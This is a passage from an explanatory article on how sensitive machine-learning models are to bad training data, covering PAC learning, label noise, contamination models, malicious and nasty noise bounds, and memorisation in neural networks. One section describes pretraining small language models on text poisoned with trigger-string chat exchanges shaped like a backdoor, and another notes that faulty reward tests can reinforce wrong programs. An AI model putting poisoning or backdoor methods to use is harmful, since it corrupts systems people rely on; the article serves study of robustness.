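# How sensitive learned systems are to bad training data

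## What does a learning algorithm assume about its training data?

In machine learning, a program works out a rule (the model) from examples (the training data), whereas ordinary software follows a rule that a programmer wrote. People may mislabel the examples, collect them in the wrong places, or pad them out with the output of older models, and sometimes an attacker deliberately inserts bad ones. How much harm this does depends on the learning method, and in particular on the conditions that must hold for the method to work. For simple methods, we can state those conditions exactly.

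Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in *Understanding Machine Learning*, start with a crude spam filter that memorises every e-mail the user has marked as spam and blocks exact repeats. It makes no mistakes on old mail but is nearly useless on new mail, because any change of wording gets a message through.

A better filter needs more general rules. Suppose its designer picks 20 words that often turn up in spam, such as "lottery" and "refund". A rule is a selection from these 20 words, and it blocks any message that contains at least one selected word. Each word is either in or out, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rules. (Logicians call a rule of this shape a disjunction. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, writes one as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per variable.)

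To choose among the million rules, the designer collects n messages x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, each either "spam" or "not spam". The empirical risk of a rule h is the share of these messages that it gets wrong:

R̂(h) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 where the rule's answer differs from the label and 0 where they agree. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training examples, here the rule with the smallest R̂(h). If blocking on "lottery" alone gets 60 of 1,000 training messages wrong, and blocking on "lottery" or "refund" gets 25 wrong, ERM chooses the two-word rule because its average error is 0.025 rather than 0.060.

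The designer doesn't really care about those 1,000 messages, since their labels are already there. What matters is the true risk R(h), the probability that the rule mislabels a message that arrives after training. ERM works to the extent that R̂ is a good stand-in for R, and in the simplest theory it rests on four premises:

- Independent draws. Which message enters the sample next does not depend on the messages already in it.
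- One distribution for training and use. The training messages come from the same mix of mail that the filter will meet later.
- Correct labels. Every message marked as spam is spam, and the others are not.
- A good rule within the class. At least one of the million rules sorts all the mail correctly. Theorists call this realisability.

The i.i.d. assumption (short for "independent and identically distributed") is that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution, the one on which the model will be used. Clean data are examples that come from that distribution and carry correct labels. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates why the single distribution matters with an animal that has learned which plants are edible in the savannah, knowledge that may be useless in a rain forest. He also points out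 that there would be nothing to learn if a fresh coin toss decided every label.

### The guarantee, and where each premise enters

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave a definition of successful learning that most of the later theory uses. The user chooses a target error α and a failure probability δ. A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) for a class of target rules if, for every distribution of examples and every target rule in the class, it returns, with probability at least 1−δ, a rule whose true error is at most α. The number of examples it needs may depend only on α, δ and the size of the problem, and there is usually a limit on computing time as well. Servedio explains that both tolerances are necessary. Some error is unavoidable because rare kinds of message may never appear in the sample, and some risk of failure is unavoidable because the whole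 sample will occasionally be unrepresentative.

Under the definition, the mail can follow any distribution, as long as that distribution is the same before and after training.

For a finite class H that contains a perfect rule, ERM meets the standard once

n ≥ (1/α)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where |H| is the number of rules. Take the spam filter with a target error of 1% and 95% confidence, so that α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Then ln|H| is about 13.9 and ln(1/δ) about 3.0, and the filter needs about 1,700 labelled messages. This is surprisingly cheap. A list of 40 words gives about a trillion rules, and the requirement rises only to about 3,100 messages. Accuracy costs more: halving the target error doubles the sample.

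*Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (Cuzzolin, 2024) gives the full proof, which is short. It concerns how likely ERM is to return a bad rule, meaning one that mislabels more than 1% of future mail.

If the training labels are correct and the class contains a perfect rule, that rule makes no mistakes on the training messages. The lowest empirical risk in the class is then zero, so the algorithm can choose a bad rule only if that rule also makes no mistakes on those messages.

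A bad rule gets less than 99% of future mail right. Its chance of getting a given training message right is also below 0.99, but only if training mail and future mail have the same distribution. Because the draws are independent, its chance of getting all 1,700 training messages right is below 0.99^1,700, or about one in 26 million. There are at most about a million bad rules, and the chance that at least one of them gets every message right is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, about 4%, which is within the 5% the designer allowed.

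The guarantee can fail if even one of its premises is false. Suppose each message appears ten times in the mailbox, so that only 170 of the 1,700 are distinct. A rule with 1% error now has a probability of 0.99¹⁷⁰, about 18%, of classifying every training message correctly, and with a million candidate rules the guarantee no longer holds. Or suppose that 5% of future mail is in a language that never occurs in the sample. A rule can mislabel all of that mail and still make no training errors, however many messages the designer collects.

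Wrong labels cause a problem one step earlier, because even a perfect rule will appear to make mistakes. If each label has a 1% chance of being wrong (a flip rate η of 0.01), about 17 of 1,700 messages will carry the wrong label, and the perfect rule will be counted as wrong on each of them. The chance that it matches all 1,700 labels is one in 26 million, the same as for a rule with a true error of 1% tested on correct labels.

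The effect of wrong labels depends partly on the algorithm. ERM still works, because it picks the rule with the lowest training error even if that error isn't zero. Servedio describes a much faster method for rules of this kind, the elimination algorithm, which starts with all 20 words selected, goes through the messages labelled "not spam", and strikes out every word that occurs in one of them. On clean data, it finds a rule with no training errors without scoring a million candidates. But if a user has filed a single lottery scam as wanted mail, the algorithm strikes out "lottery" permanently, whereas for ERM the same mistake is one error in 1,700. ERM is less sensitive to such mistakes, but finding the rule with the lowest error can be computationally hard. Diochnos gives the example of monotone conjunctions, which in the spam filter would be rules that require all the selected words to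 be present.

Theorists have loosened some of the premises. In agnostic learning, no rule in the class has to be perfect, and ERM only has to come within a gap γ of the best one. The bound that Cuzzolin quotes for this case amounts to n ≥ (2/γ²)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)). For the spam filter and a gap of one percentage point, that is about 350,000 messages, some 200 times as many as before. Bad labels remain a problem, because the "best" rule is the one that best predicts the labels as they stand in the data, including the wrong ones.

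For infinite classes, which include neural networks, ln|H| is replaced by measures of how flexible the class is, such as how well its rules can match labels set by coin tosses. For large networks, these bounds are usually too loose to predict the actual error. The assumption of a single distribution is harder to remove. Cuzzolin tried allowing the training data and the data seen in use to come from different members of a family of distributions. The first step of the proof then failed, because a rule that is perfect under one member may make mistakes under another. He could restore that step by assuming that every member has a perfect rule of its own, but he did not complete a bound.

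### Kinds of bad data

The premises give a way of sorting bad data by what it breaks.

| Kind of bad data | In the spam filter | Premise it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Users sometimes press the wrong button | Correct labels |
| Systematic label errors | Users report newsletters as spam because that is quicker than unsubscribing | Correct labels |
| Unrepresentative sampling | All the training mail comes from one office | One distribution for training and use |
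| Model-generated data | An older filter supplies the labels, or a language model writes sample messages | Correct labels if a model does the labelling; one distribution if it writes the messages |
| Planted examples | A spammer gets misleading messages into the training set | Potentially the labels, the single distribution and independence |

Label noise means wrong labels on otherwise ordinary examples. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes symmetric noise, where every example is equally likely to be mislabeled, from class-conditional noise, where the likelihood depends on the true label, and instance-dependent noise, where it also depends on the example itself. Newsletters wrongly reported as spam are a case of instance-dependent noise. If users report more than half of them, a rule that blocks newsletters scores better on the training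 data than one that lets them through, and collecting more mail from the same users won't change that. Accidental slips at a constant rate below one half do less harm because, on average, they don't change how the rules rank.

Errors in labels from an older model tend to be systematic. Diochnos notes that such a model can be biased on some parts of the data and label them wrongly more than half the time. Unrepresentative sampling is one source of distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the system is used on.

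Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change the resulting model. Diochnos distinguishes it from noise by how the examples are selected. Under noise, the examples that can be corrupted are determined at random, while in data poisoning the attacker chooses them, up to a limit. Seventeen random errors among 1,700 messages scatter over all kinds of mail, but an attacker who can corrupt seventeen messages can concentrate on those that contain one particular word. The training examples may also no longer be independent, because each planted example may depend on the rest of the data.

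A single formula covers many of these cases. Let P be the distribution of clean data, Q the distribution of the bad examples, and ε the contamination rate, the share of training examples that are bad in any way. The training data then come from the contaminated distribution

(1−ε)P + εQ

which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) describes the mechanism behind it: for each observation a biased coin decides between P, with probability 1−ε, and Q, with probability ε. Random label errors fit the formula if Q is ordinary mail with every label reversed, in which case ε equals the flip rate η. The true risk of a rule is still its error on P alone. But its expected error on the contaminated training data splits the way the formula does, into (1−ε) times its error on P plus ε times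 its error on Q, and ERM looks for the rule that makes this sum small. A larger sample brings ERM closer to the minimum of the sum, which need not be the minimum for P. In practice the designer seldom knows ε or Q. According to *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), statisticians commonly calculate as if the data were clean even when they are not.

The formula cannot represent missing data. A type of mail that makes up 5% of P makes up at least (1−ε) × 5% of the mixture, so it cannot disappear unless the contamination rate is 100%. Representing omissions requires a stronger model. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) contrasts Huber's adversary, who can only add points, with a strong adversary, who sees the whole sample first and can then both add and remove points. Under the strong adversary, leaving out that type of mail counts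 as corrupting about 5% of the data.

### What plays the part of the label in a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers train it in stages, and each stage has a counterpart to the spam label.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage, and it uses general text, much of it from the web. The label at each position is the next token in the document. The developers measure error as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, instead of counting each error as 0 or 1. They then adjust the network to lower the average. This is still empirical risk minimisation, but only approximately, because nobody can search all possible networks for the best one.

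When a language model learns to predict the next word, the text itself supplies the labels, and in a narrow sense they cannot be wrong. If a web page falsely claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, "Moon" is still the correct next word. The sentence is bad data only if people want the model to do something other than imitate the web faithfully, which they usually do. The i.i.d. assumption is doubtful here too, because web pages copy one another and the questions users ask a chatbot are not a random sample of web text.

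The smaller stages that follow, which shape the model's behaviour, are called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the network to reproduce the answers token by token. The answer is the label, so a wrong answer is a wrong label, much as in the spam filter.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a numerical score, the reward, takes the place of the label. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Sometimes the score comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Those choices are the reward model's labels, and mistakes in them can pass into the reward. For programming and mathematics, the score often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes a set of tests.

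In reinforcement learning, a reward scores an answer without showing a better one. The examples come from the model itself, so their distribution cannot stay fixed as training changes the model. A faulty test that accepts a wrong program is like a mislabelled example, except that the model will then write more programs of the same kind, which the test will also accept.

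## How far can a small share of bad data move a model?

The mean is about the simplest model anyone fits to data. Suppose the clean data follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone replaces a random 1% of the values with 100. The mean moves from 0 to 1, since 1% of 100 is 1. The median, the value with half the data on each side, moves by about 0.013. All the bad values lie above the median, so the lower half of the data comes entirely from the clean 99%, and the median shifts to the point with 50.5% of the bell curve below it. If the bad values were a million instead of 100, the mean would move to 10,000, but the median would still be about 0.013 because it doesn't depend on how far above it the bad values lie.

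| Share of values set to 100 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 25 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 40 | 0.97 |
| 49% | 49 | 2.06 |
| 51% | 51 | 100 |

In the late 1960s the statistician Frank Hampel, building on Huber's work on contaminated distributions, introduced two measures of how sensitive an estimate is to bad data. One of them, the breakdown point, is the smallest contamination rate at which bad data can push an estimate arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean, because a single large enough value can move the mean any distance, and 50% for the median.

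The influence function covers the other end of the scale, where contamination is very slight. It gives the shift in the estimate per unit of contamination when all the bad data sit at one value z:

influence(z) = limit, as ε → 0, of (estimate with contamination ε − clean estimate) / ε

The influence of a bad point at z on the mean of the bell curve is z, which has no upper limit. Its influence on the median is about 1.25 if z is above the centre and −1.25 if it is below, however far away z is. Multiplying 1.25 by a bad-data share of ε = 0.01 gives a shift of 0.0125, close to the exact shift of 0.0127.

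### From averages to fitted models

The mean and the median are both cases of empirical risk minimisation. The mean minimises the average squared distance to the data, and the median minimises the average absolute distance. The same reasoning therefore extends to any model whose parameters come from minimising a smooth average loss.

A model with parameters θ has average loss L_P(θ) on clean data and L_Q(θ) on the bad examples. If a fraction ε of the training data is bad, training minimises (1−ε)L_P(θ) + εL_Q(θ). Two quantities determine how far the trained parameters end up from θ₀, the best parameters for clean data.

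The first, g, is the slope of L_Q at θ₀, with one entry per parameter. It measures how hard and in which direction the bad examples pull a model that already fits the clean data. Bad examples that the clean model already predicts well have almost no pull.

The second, H, is the curvature of L_P at θ₀, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how steeply the clean loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Where the clean data determine a parameter precisely, H is large and bad data move that parameter very little.

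At the minimum of the mixture the two slopes must cancel. Near θ₀ the slope of the clean loss is about H(θ−θ₀), and the bad data contribute about εg, so to first order H(θ−θ₀) + εg = 0, which gives

θ − θ₀ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

The parameters move in proportion to ε. The error on clean data rises much more slowly at first, because θ₀ is the bottom of a valley and the ground there is level. Putting the shift into the formula for a valley with curvature H gives a rise in clean loss of

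½ε² gᵀH⁻¹g

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a full proof and also allows the evaluation loss to have a different curvature from the training loss. The result is easy to check for the mean. With squared distance as the loss, H is 2 and bad values at 100 give g = −200, so 1% contamination moves the estimate by 0.01 × 200/2 = 1, as before. The average squared error on clean data doubles from 1 to 2. At 0.1% contamination, the estimate moves by 0.1 and the error rises only to 1.01, so a tenth of the bad data causes a hundredth of the increase in error.

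Rare features are easy to corrupt because H is small in their directions. Suppose a spam filter has one adjustable weight per word, and "lottery" occurs in 10% of messages while "annuity" occurs in 0.01%. Changing the weight of "annuity" affects the scores of very few messages, so the curvature in that direction is about a thousand times smaller than for "lottery". The same few mislabelled messages would then move the weight of "annuity" about a thousand times as far, as long as the shift is small enough for the approximation to hold. The average error barely changes because so few messages contain the word, but the filter may now be wrong about most of the messages that do.

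In a language model, one training token pulls on each output score by the difference between the predicted probability and the target, which is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other token. This difference is never larger than 1 in size, so a single absurd token has a limited pull on the scores, whereas a single absurd value can move a mean by any amount. How far the token moves the network's weights also depends on how the weights feed into the scores and on H.

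The ε² result holds only if the loss is smooth, the clean optimum has positive curvature in every direction, and the comparison starts from that optimum. Large neural networks probably don't meet the last two conditions, because their loss is nearly flat in many directions and developers usually stop training while it is still falling. Where the loss still slopes, a small shift in the parameters changes it roughly in proportion to the shift, so part of the damage is proportional to ε rather than ε².

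### Language models trained on poisoned text

Halder and colleagues measured the relation directly by pretraining small language models, from about 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on ordinary web text with various shares of poison mixed in. For comparison, they trained clean models with the same design, number of training tokens and schedule. A full training run used about 8.7 billion tokens for the smallest model and about 40 billion for the largest.

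The poison consisted of short chat exchanges, scattered at random among the web documents, in which the user enters a fixed string of odd characters and gets a useless answer. In one series of runs the answer was random gibberish, and in the other it was French text translated from English documents. This is the form of a backdoor, but the researchers wanted to know how much worse the model became at predicting normal text. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and recorded the percentage by which the poisoned model's perplexity on clean text exceeded that of its clean twin.

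The excess is roughly proportional to εˢ, a power law whose exponent s is not a whole number and changes during training. Early in training s is near 1, and it then rises in the larger models and falls in the smaller ones.

The exponent s matters when deciding how much effort to put into cleaning data. If s is 2, removing half of the bad data removes three quarters of the damage. If s is 1.5, it removes about 65%, and if s is 1, only half. Cutting the share of bad data from 1% to 0.01% reduces the damage by a factor of 10,000 if s is 2, but only 100 if s is 1.

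If the losses are analytic, a strict form of smoothness, the damage is a sum of whole powers of ε, and the lowest power dominates when ε is very small. Halder and colleagues prove that this power is generally 2 when the clean model is at its optimum. An exponent of, say, 1.4 that held all the way down to ε = 0 would therefore require something that isn't smooth in this sense.

Their candidate combines heavy-tailed data with truncation. In insurance, for example, a few enormous claims make up much of the total, so an analyst who wants the average claim needs to include them. But a single fraudulent claim could ruin the estimate, so the analyst caps every claim at some level τ. Lowering the cap limits the influence of fraudulent claims but discards more information about the real large ones.

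Suppose the chance that a genuine claim exceeds t is t⁻ᵏ, where a smaller k means a heavier tail. Apart from constant factors, a cap at τ lowers the estimated average by τ^(−(k−1)), while fraudulent claims at the cap raise it by ετ. The two are equal when τ = ε^(−1/k). With k = 2 and 1% fraud, the best cap is about 10 and each error is about 0.1. With 0.01% fraud, the best cap is about 100 and each error is about 0.01. The loss depends on the square of the error, so in general the damage is proportional to

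ε^(2−2/k)

That is ε for k = 2 and ε^1.5 for k = 4, and it approaches the usual ε² as the tail gets thinner. The smooth argument fails here because the best cap depends on ε and goes to infinity as ε goes to zero.

Halder and colleagues then solve exactly a regression problem of this kind, with many parameters and examples that each bear on only one parameter. The exponent depends on how much data there is per parameter. When every parameter has plenty of examples, the clean ones dilute the bad ones and the exponent is 2−2/k. When each has only a handful, most parameters are unaffected, but the rest have too few clean examples to outweigh a bad one and end up badly wrong, and the exponent drops to k/(k+2). For k = 2 the two exponents are 1 and 0.5, so cutting the bad data a hundredfold reduces the damage a hundredfold in the first case but only tenfold in the second. Their simulations of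 the regression problem match both exponents and show a gradual change from one to the other.

All of this is proved for the regression problem, and extending it to language models requires several assumptions. The researchers approximate the loss late in training as a simple valley and treat the optimiser's step-size adjustments as fixed. In such a valley, training for a limited time acts like a cap, because the model learns along the steep directions and moves little along the flattest ones. They also assume that the spread of flat directions has a heavy tail, and that both what remains to be learned from the clean data and the influence of the poison follow power laws across those directions. Their evidence for the heavy tail is a measurement on one model of about 168 million parameters, partway through training. They write that several of the assumptions "have not yet been validated experimentally",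 and they call the account a plausible mechanism rather than an established one.

At least for the larger models, the non-integer power may simply be the sum of a linear and a quadratic term in ε, which over a limited range can look very much like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2. At any fixed length of training, the researchers' formula for language models contains only those two terms. It gives a non-integer power only if training gets longer as ε gets smaller, so they have to assume that their runs happened to be about the right length. Some linear term is likely anyway, because with equal token budgets the poisoned model has trained on less clean text than its clean counterpart, at a point where more clean text would still have helped. Runs at much lower poison rates could separate the two explanations, and the researchers say that the small-ε range needs further experiments.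 For now, it seems fairly safe to say that damage to these models does not shrink as fast as ε² over the range tested.

### The worst case

So far only the amount of bad data has varied, but an adversary can also choose the kind of bad data to suit the amount. In 1985, a year after defining PAC learning, Valiant proposed a model of this, now called malicious noise. Each example the learner receives is clean with probability 1−ε. With probability ε, it is any example and label the adversary chooses. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution and the current state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power.

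Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit that holds for every learning algorithm, however slow or clever. A learner with target error α cannot tolerate a malicious share of

ε = α/(1+α)

or more. They draw positive and negative examples from separate sources, but the idea is easier to see with a single source, and two kinds of message are enough.

Suppose a fraction α of clean mail mentions refunds, and everyone agrees that the rest is legitimate. The refund messages are either all spam (world A) or all legitimate (world B), and the learner has to find out which. In either world, the adversary sends a refund message with the wrong label whenever it can.

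Correctly labeled refund messages then make up (1−ε)α of the training data, and mislabeled ones make up ε. These shares are equal exactly when ε = α/(1+α). With ε = 10%, refund messages make up 11.1% of clean mail, and 1,000 training messages contain on average 800 ordinary ones, 100 refund messages marked as spam and 100 marked as legitimate. Every possible training set has the same probability in world A as in world B, so a learner cannot tell the worlds apart, however many messages it gets from the same source. Whatever it decides about refund mail is wrong in one of the worlds, and its error there is 11.1%.

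In this technique, which Kearns and Li call the method of induced distributions, the adversary makes two different truths produce the same data. The spam filter in the previous section has a target error of 1%, so the limit is 0.99% malicious messages, or about 17 in 1,700.

If the learner may return a rule that tosses a coin for each refund message, the limit becomes 2α/(1+2α), which allows about twice as much bad data. Such a rule gets half of the refund messages right in either world, so its expected error is half the size of the disputed group. With ε = 10%, that is 5.6% instead of 11.1%. The original formula applies to rules that always give the same answer to the same message.

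This linear limit doesn't contradict the ε² result. For a fixed disputed group, the learner's error as a function of ε behaves more like the breakdown of the median. Given enough data, ERM gets the whole group right until wrong labels are at least as common as correct ones, and then it gets the whole group wrong. An adversary with less bad data picks a smaller group. In a collection of a million messages, 101 bad ones are enough to outnumber 100 genuine ones on some narrow subject, though they are only about 0.01% of the total. The number of bad examples needed therefore depends much more on the amount of clean evidence about the disputed point than on the total amount of data.

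Bad data may do less damage in practice than in the proof. Mahloujifar et al. (2018) point out that Kearns and Li's result relies on particular "pathological" distributions, constructed for the proof. The argument also needs two candidate rules that differ only on the disputed group. An inflexible class of rules may not contain such a pair, because a rule that is wrong about refund mail would also be wrong about a lot of undisputed mail, and the clean examples would reveal the error. Large neural networks can make an exception for almost any group, so they probably get less protection from this limit.

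In principle, a learner can nearly achieve the limit. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that empirical risk minimization (ERM) keeps the error within a constant multiple of ε, the share of malicious examples, for every class that is learnable from clean data. A small share can therefore cause only a proportionally small error on average.

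But ERM can be computationally hard, and fast methods often tolerate far less bad data. Kearns and Li studied rules that require a message to contain all of several words. They proved that an efficient algorithm that learned such rules, returned rules of the same type and tolerated close to the limit would also improve on the best known method for set cover, a hard optimisation problem. They also found low limits for methods that learn from only one kind of label, such as the previous section's elimination algorithm, which uses only messages marked "not spam", and showed that using both kinds can raise the tolerable rate.

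For halfspaces, rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, the guaranteed tolerance for bad data can be far below the theoretical limit. According to Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, Kearns and Li's general analysis guarantees a tolerance of order α/d, where α is the target error and d is the number of features. Ignoring constant factors, a target error of 1% with 1,000 features gives a tolerance of 0.001% bad data, about a thousandth of the theoretical limit. Much better guarantees exist if the clean data follow a well-behaved distribution, such as the bell curve. For such data, Awasthi and colleagues found an efficient method in 2017 that tolerates a constant fraction of α regardless of the number of features, and Shen proved that it needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d. The method gives less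 weight to suspicious outliers, an idea related to the robust estimators discussed later.

Another general method takes less computation. Suppose an efficient algorithm needs m clean examples. If the malicious share is well below 1/m, most samples of that size contain no bad examples, and the algorithm works unchanged. Kearns and Li extended this to a share of order (ln m)/m. At that rate, about one in m samples of m examples is clean, so a learner that trains on many separate samples and tests the results will eventually find a good one. For m = 1,700, the tolerable share rises from about 0.06% to about 0.4%, again ignoring constants.

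Random errors in labels, which the next section takes up, are mild by comparison.

### When the adversary chooses what to remove

Under malicious noise, chance decides which examples the adversary may replace, so the adversary cannot choose which good messages are lost. Under nasty noise, the adversary first sees the whole clean sample and then chooses which examples to corrupt, up to about a share ε of them. Nasty noise is the classification counterpart of the strong adversary in the previous section, and it is closer than malicious noise to what Diochnos calls poisoning.

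The nasty adversary's extra power raises the lowest error a learner can guarantee. Suppose refund mail makes up 20% of clean messages, so a sample of 1,000 contains about 200. With ε = 10%, a nasty adversary can relabel 100 of these. The two labels are again tied, but now over 20% of the mail instead of 11.1%. Blanc and colleagues report that, for any class that meets mild conditions, the best error a deterministic rule can guarantee is ε/(1−ε) under malicious noise and 2ε under nasty noise.

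| Bad share ε | Malicious noise | Malicious noise, coin tosses allowed | Nasty noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 20% |
| 20% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |

A factor of about two is a modest gap. Blanc and colleagues asked whether it grows when the learner has to finish in a reasonable time, and found that the answer depends on what the learner knows about the distribution.

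If the algorithm has to work for every distribution, as in Valiant's original definition, any class that an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise at rate ε can also be learned efficiently under nasty noise at the same rate. The error rises from α to about α(1−ε) + ε. If α is ε/(1−ε), the lowest possible error under malicious noise, this comes to 2ε, the lowest possible error under nasty noise.

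If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise that efficient algorithms can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. For example, there is a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately with a certain rate of malicious noise, but nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate keeps every efficient algorithm below 51% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The class is artificial, built from cryptographic functions and error-correcting codes, so the result doesn't show that such large gaps are typical.

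The gap shrinks back to a factor of two for a large group of ordinary algorithms, those that ignore contradictory examples. Adding the same message to the training data twice, once as spam and once as legitimate, doesn't change their output. An adversary who cannot delete a genuine example can therefore cancel it by adding a copy with the opposite label. Replacing a good example with a bad one then takes two additions, one to cancel and one to mislead. As a result, an algorithm of this kind that withstands malicious noise at rate ε can be turned into one that withstands nasty noise at any rate below ε/2. Blanc and colleagues also prove, under the same cryptographic assumption, that no general conversion can do better.

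ERM on counted errors belongs to this group, because a contradictory pair adds exactly one mistake to every rule and leaves the rules' ranking unchanged. Networks trained on −ln p don't quite belong, because a contradictory pair pushes their predicted probability towards one half. This changes the model, so the factor of two doesn't automatically carry over.

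## What do wrong labels and wrong rewards do to a model?

Suppose each training label has the same probability η of being wrong, whatever the message says. A rule that misclassifies a share R of clean mail then disagrees with the noisy labels in two cases. Either the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1−R)η, or the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability R(1−η). If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two labels. Adding the two cases gives

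noisy error = η + (1−2η) × clean error

When 20% of labels are flipped at random (η = 0.2), a rule with 5% clean error disagrees with 23% of the noisy labels, and a rule with 10% clean error disagrees with 26%. Noisy error equals η + (1−2η) × clean error, and 1−2η is positive for every flip rate below one half. The rule with the lowest noisy error therefore also has the lowest clean error, and ERM finds it given enough data, as Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proved in 1988. For a target error of 1%, the limit on malicious examples was 0.99% of the data, whereas random flips can affect 49% of the labels.

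Learning from randomly flipped labels takes more data. At a flip rate of η = 0.2, the gap between the two rules' error rates shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3. The number of examples needed to tell two error rates apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so random flips multiply that number by about 1/(1−2η)².

| Flip rate η | What is left of a 5-point gap | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
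|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 points | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 3 points | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 2 points | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 1 point | 25 times |
| 49% | 0.1 points | 2,500 times |

The spam filter that needed 1,700 messages with clean labels would need roughly 4,700 if 20% of the labels were flipped and 42,500 if 40% were, ignoring constant factors.

### Uneven flips and convex losses

Under instance-dependent noise, the flip rate η(x) varies between messages, and a mistake on message x contributes to a rule's noisy error with weight 1−2η(x). Suppose rule A misclassifies 5% of mail, all personal letters, whose labels are wrong 5% of the time. Those mistakes add 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 points, to its noisy error. Rule B misclassifies 10% of mail, all newsletters, whose labels are wrong 40% of the time, so its mistakes add only 0.10 × 0.2, or 2 points. Rule B therefore has the lower noisy error, although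 it makes twice as many mistakes. A perfect rule would still have a lower noisy error than either, as long as every flip rate is below one half. If users report most newsletters as spam, the flip rate for newsletters is above one half and the weight is negative, so misclassifying them lowers the noisy error.

The identity also applies only when the loss is the number of errors, and finding the rule with the fewest errors can take too long. Many methods instead minimise a convex loss, a bowl-shaped function of the weights that a program can follow downhill. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (2008), Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed that randomly flipped labels can ruin the result.

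A small version of their construction has four equally common messages, all of them spam. A rule multiplies each of a message's two features by a weight, adds the results and classifies the message as spam if the sum is positive.

| Message | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score with weights 1 and 0 | Score after training with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.64 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
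| C and D (identical) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The loss is −ln p, where p = 1/(1+e⁻ˢ) is the spam probability for a score s. With clean labels, higher scores always reduce the loss, so training keeps raising the first weight, and the model ends up classifying all four messages correctly.

With a fifth of the labels flipped, a very high score for A increases the loss, because one copy of A in five is labeled "not spam". The best score for A alone is ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. The first weight therefore stops at 1.64, where it adds only 0.08 to the scores of B, C and D. Raising the second weight increases B's score five times as much as it lowers C's or D's, so training raises it to about 2.6, and C and D are classified as "not spam". The rule misclassifies half of all spam, although a perfect rule exists and ERM on counted errors would find it.

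Long and Servedio studied a family of boosting algorithms, which add up many weak rules by minimising a convex loss. They proved that for each algorithm and every flip rate between zero and one half, there is a data set that the algorithm learns perfectly when the labels are clean, but on which it does no better than a coin toss when labels are flipped at that rate.

The failure occurs only if the model is inflexible. A model that could give each message its own score would settle at 1.39 for all four and get them all right. But that assumes each message appears many times. If a message appears once, with a wrong label, a flexible model can learn the wrong label.

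### Networks that memorise their errors

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats and trucks. Standard networks still reached zero training error, so a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that the labels are meaningful. On new images, the networks were right about 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes.

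How much memorised errors hurt depends on how the model handles inputs that fall between its training examples. Suppose that similar messages always have the same true label and that the flip rate is 20%. A filter that copies the label of the most similar training message gets 20% of new mail wrong. A filter that takes a majority vote among the 15 most similar messages gets about 0.4% wrong.

Neural networks seem to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual exceptions, as *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) found. When some of the training labels are random, accuracy on clean test data rises early in training and then falls as the network fits the errors. Stopping early can therefore avoid much of the damage. A plausible reason for this order is that examples of the same pattern push the weights in the same direction, while random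 errors push in scattered directions and the network has to fit them one at a time.

Also in 2017, in *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, David Rolnick and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their networks still achieved more than 90% accuracy on clean test images. The correct label was still the most common, which helps explain the result. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, 101 examples of a "7" include on average 11 labelled "7" and 10 with each other label. As in the two-label case, the networks needed more clean data as the noise increased.

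These experiments are nearly a decade old and concern image classifiers. Researchers have recently found the same order of learning in language models, but those models produce their own training examples, which changes the effect of a wrong label.

### When an answer key decides the reward

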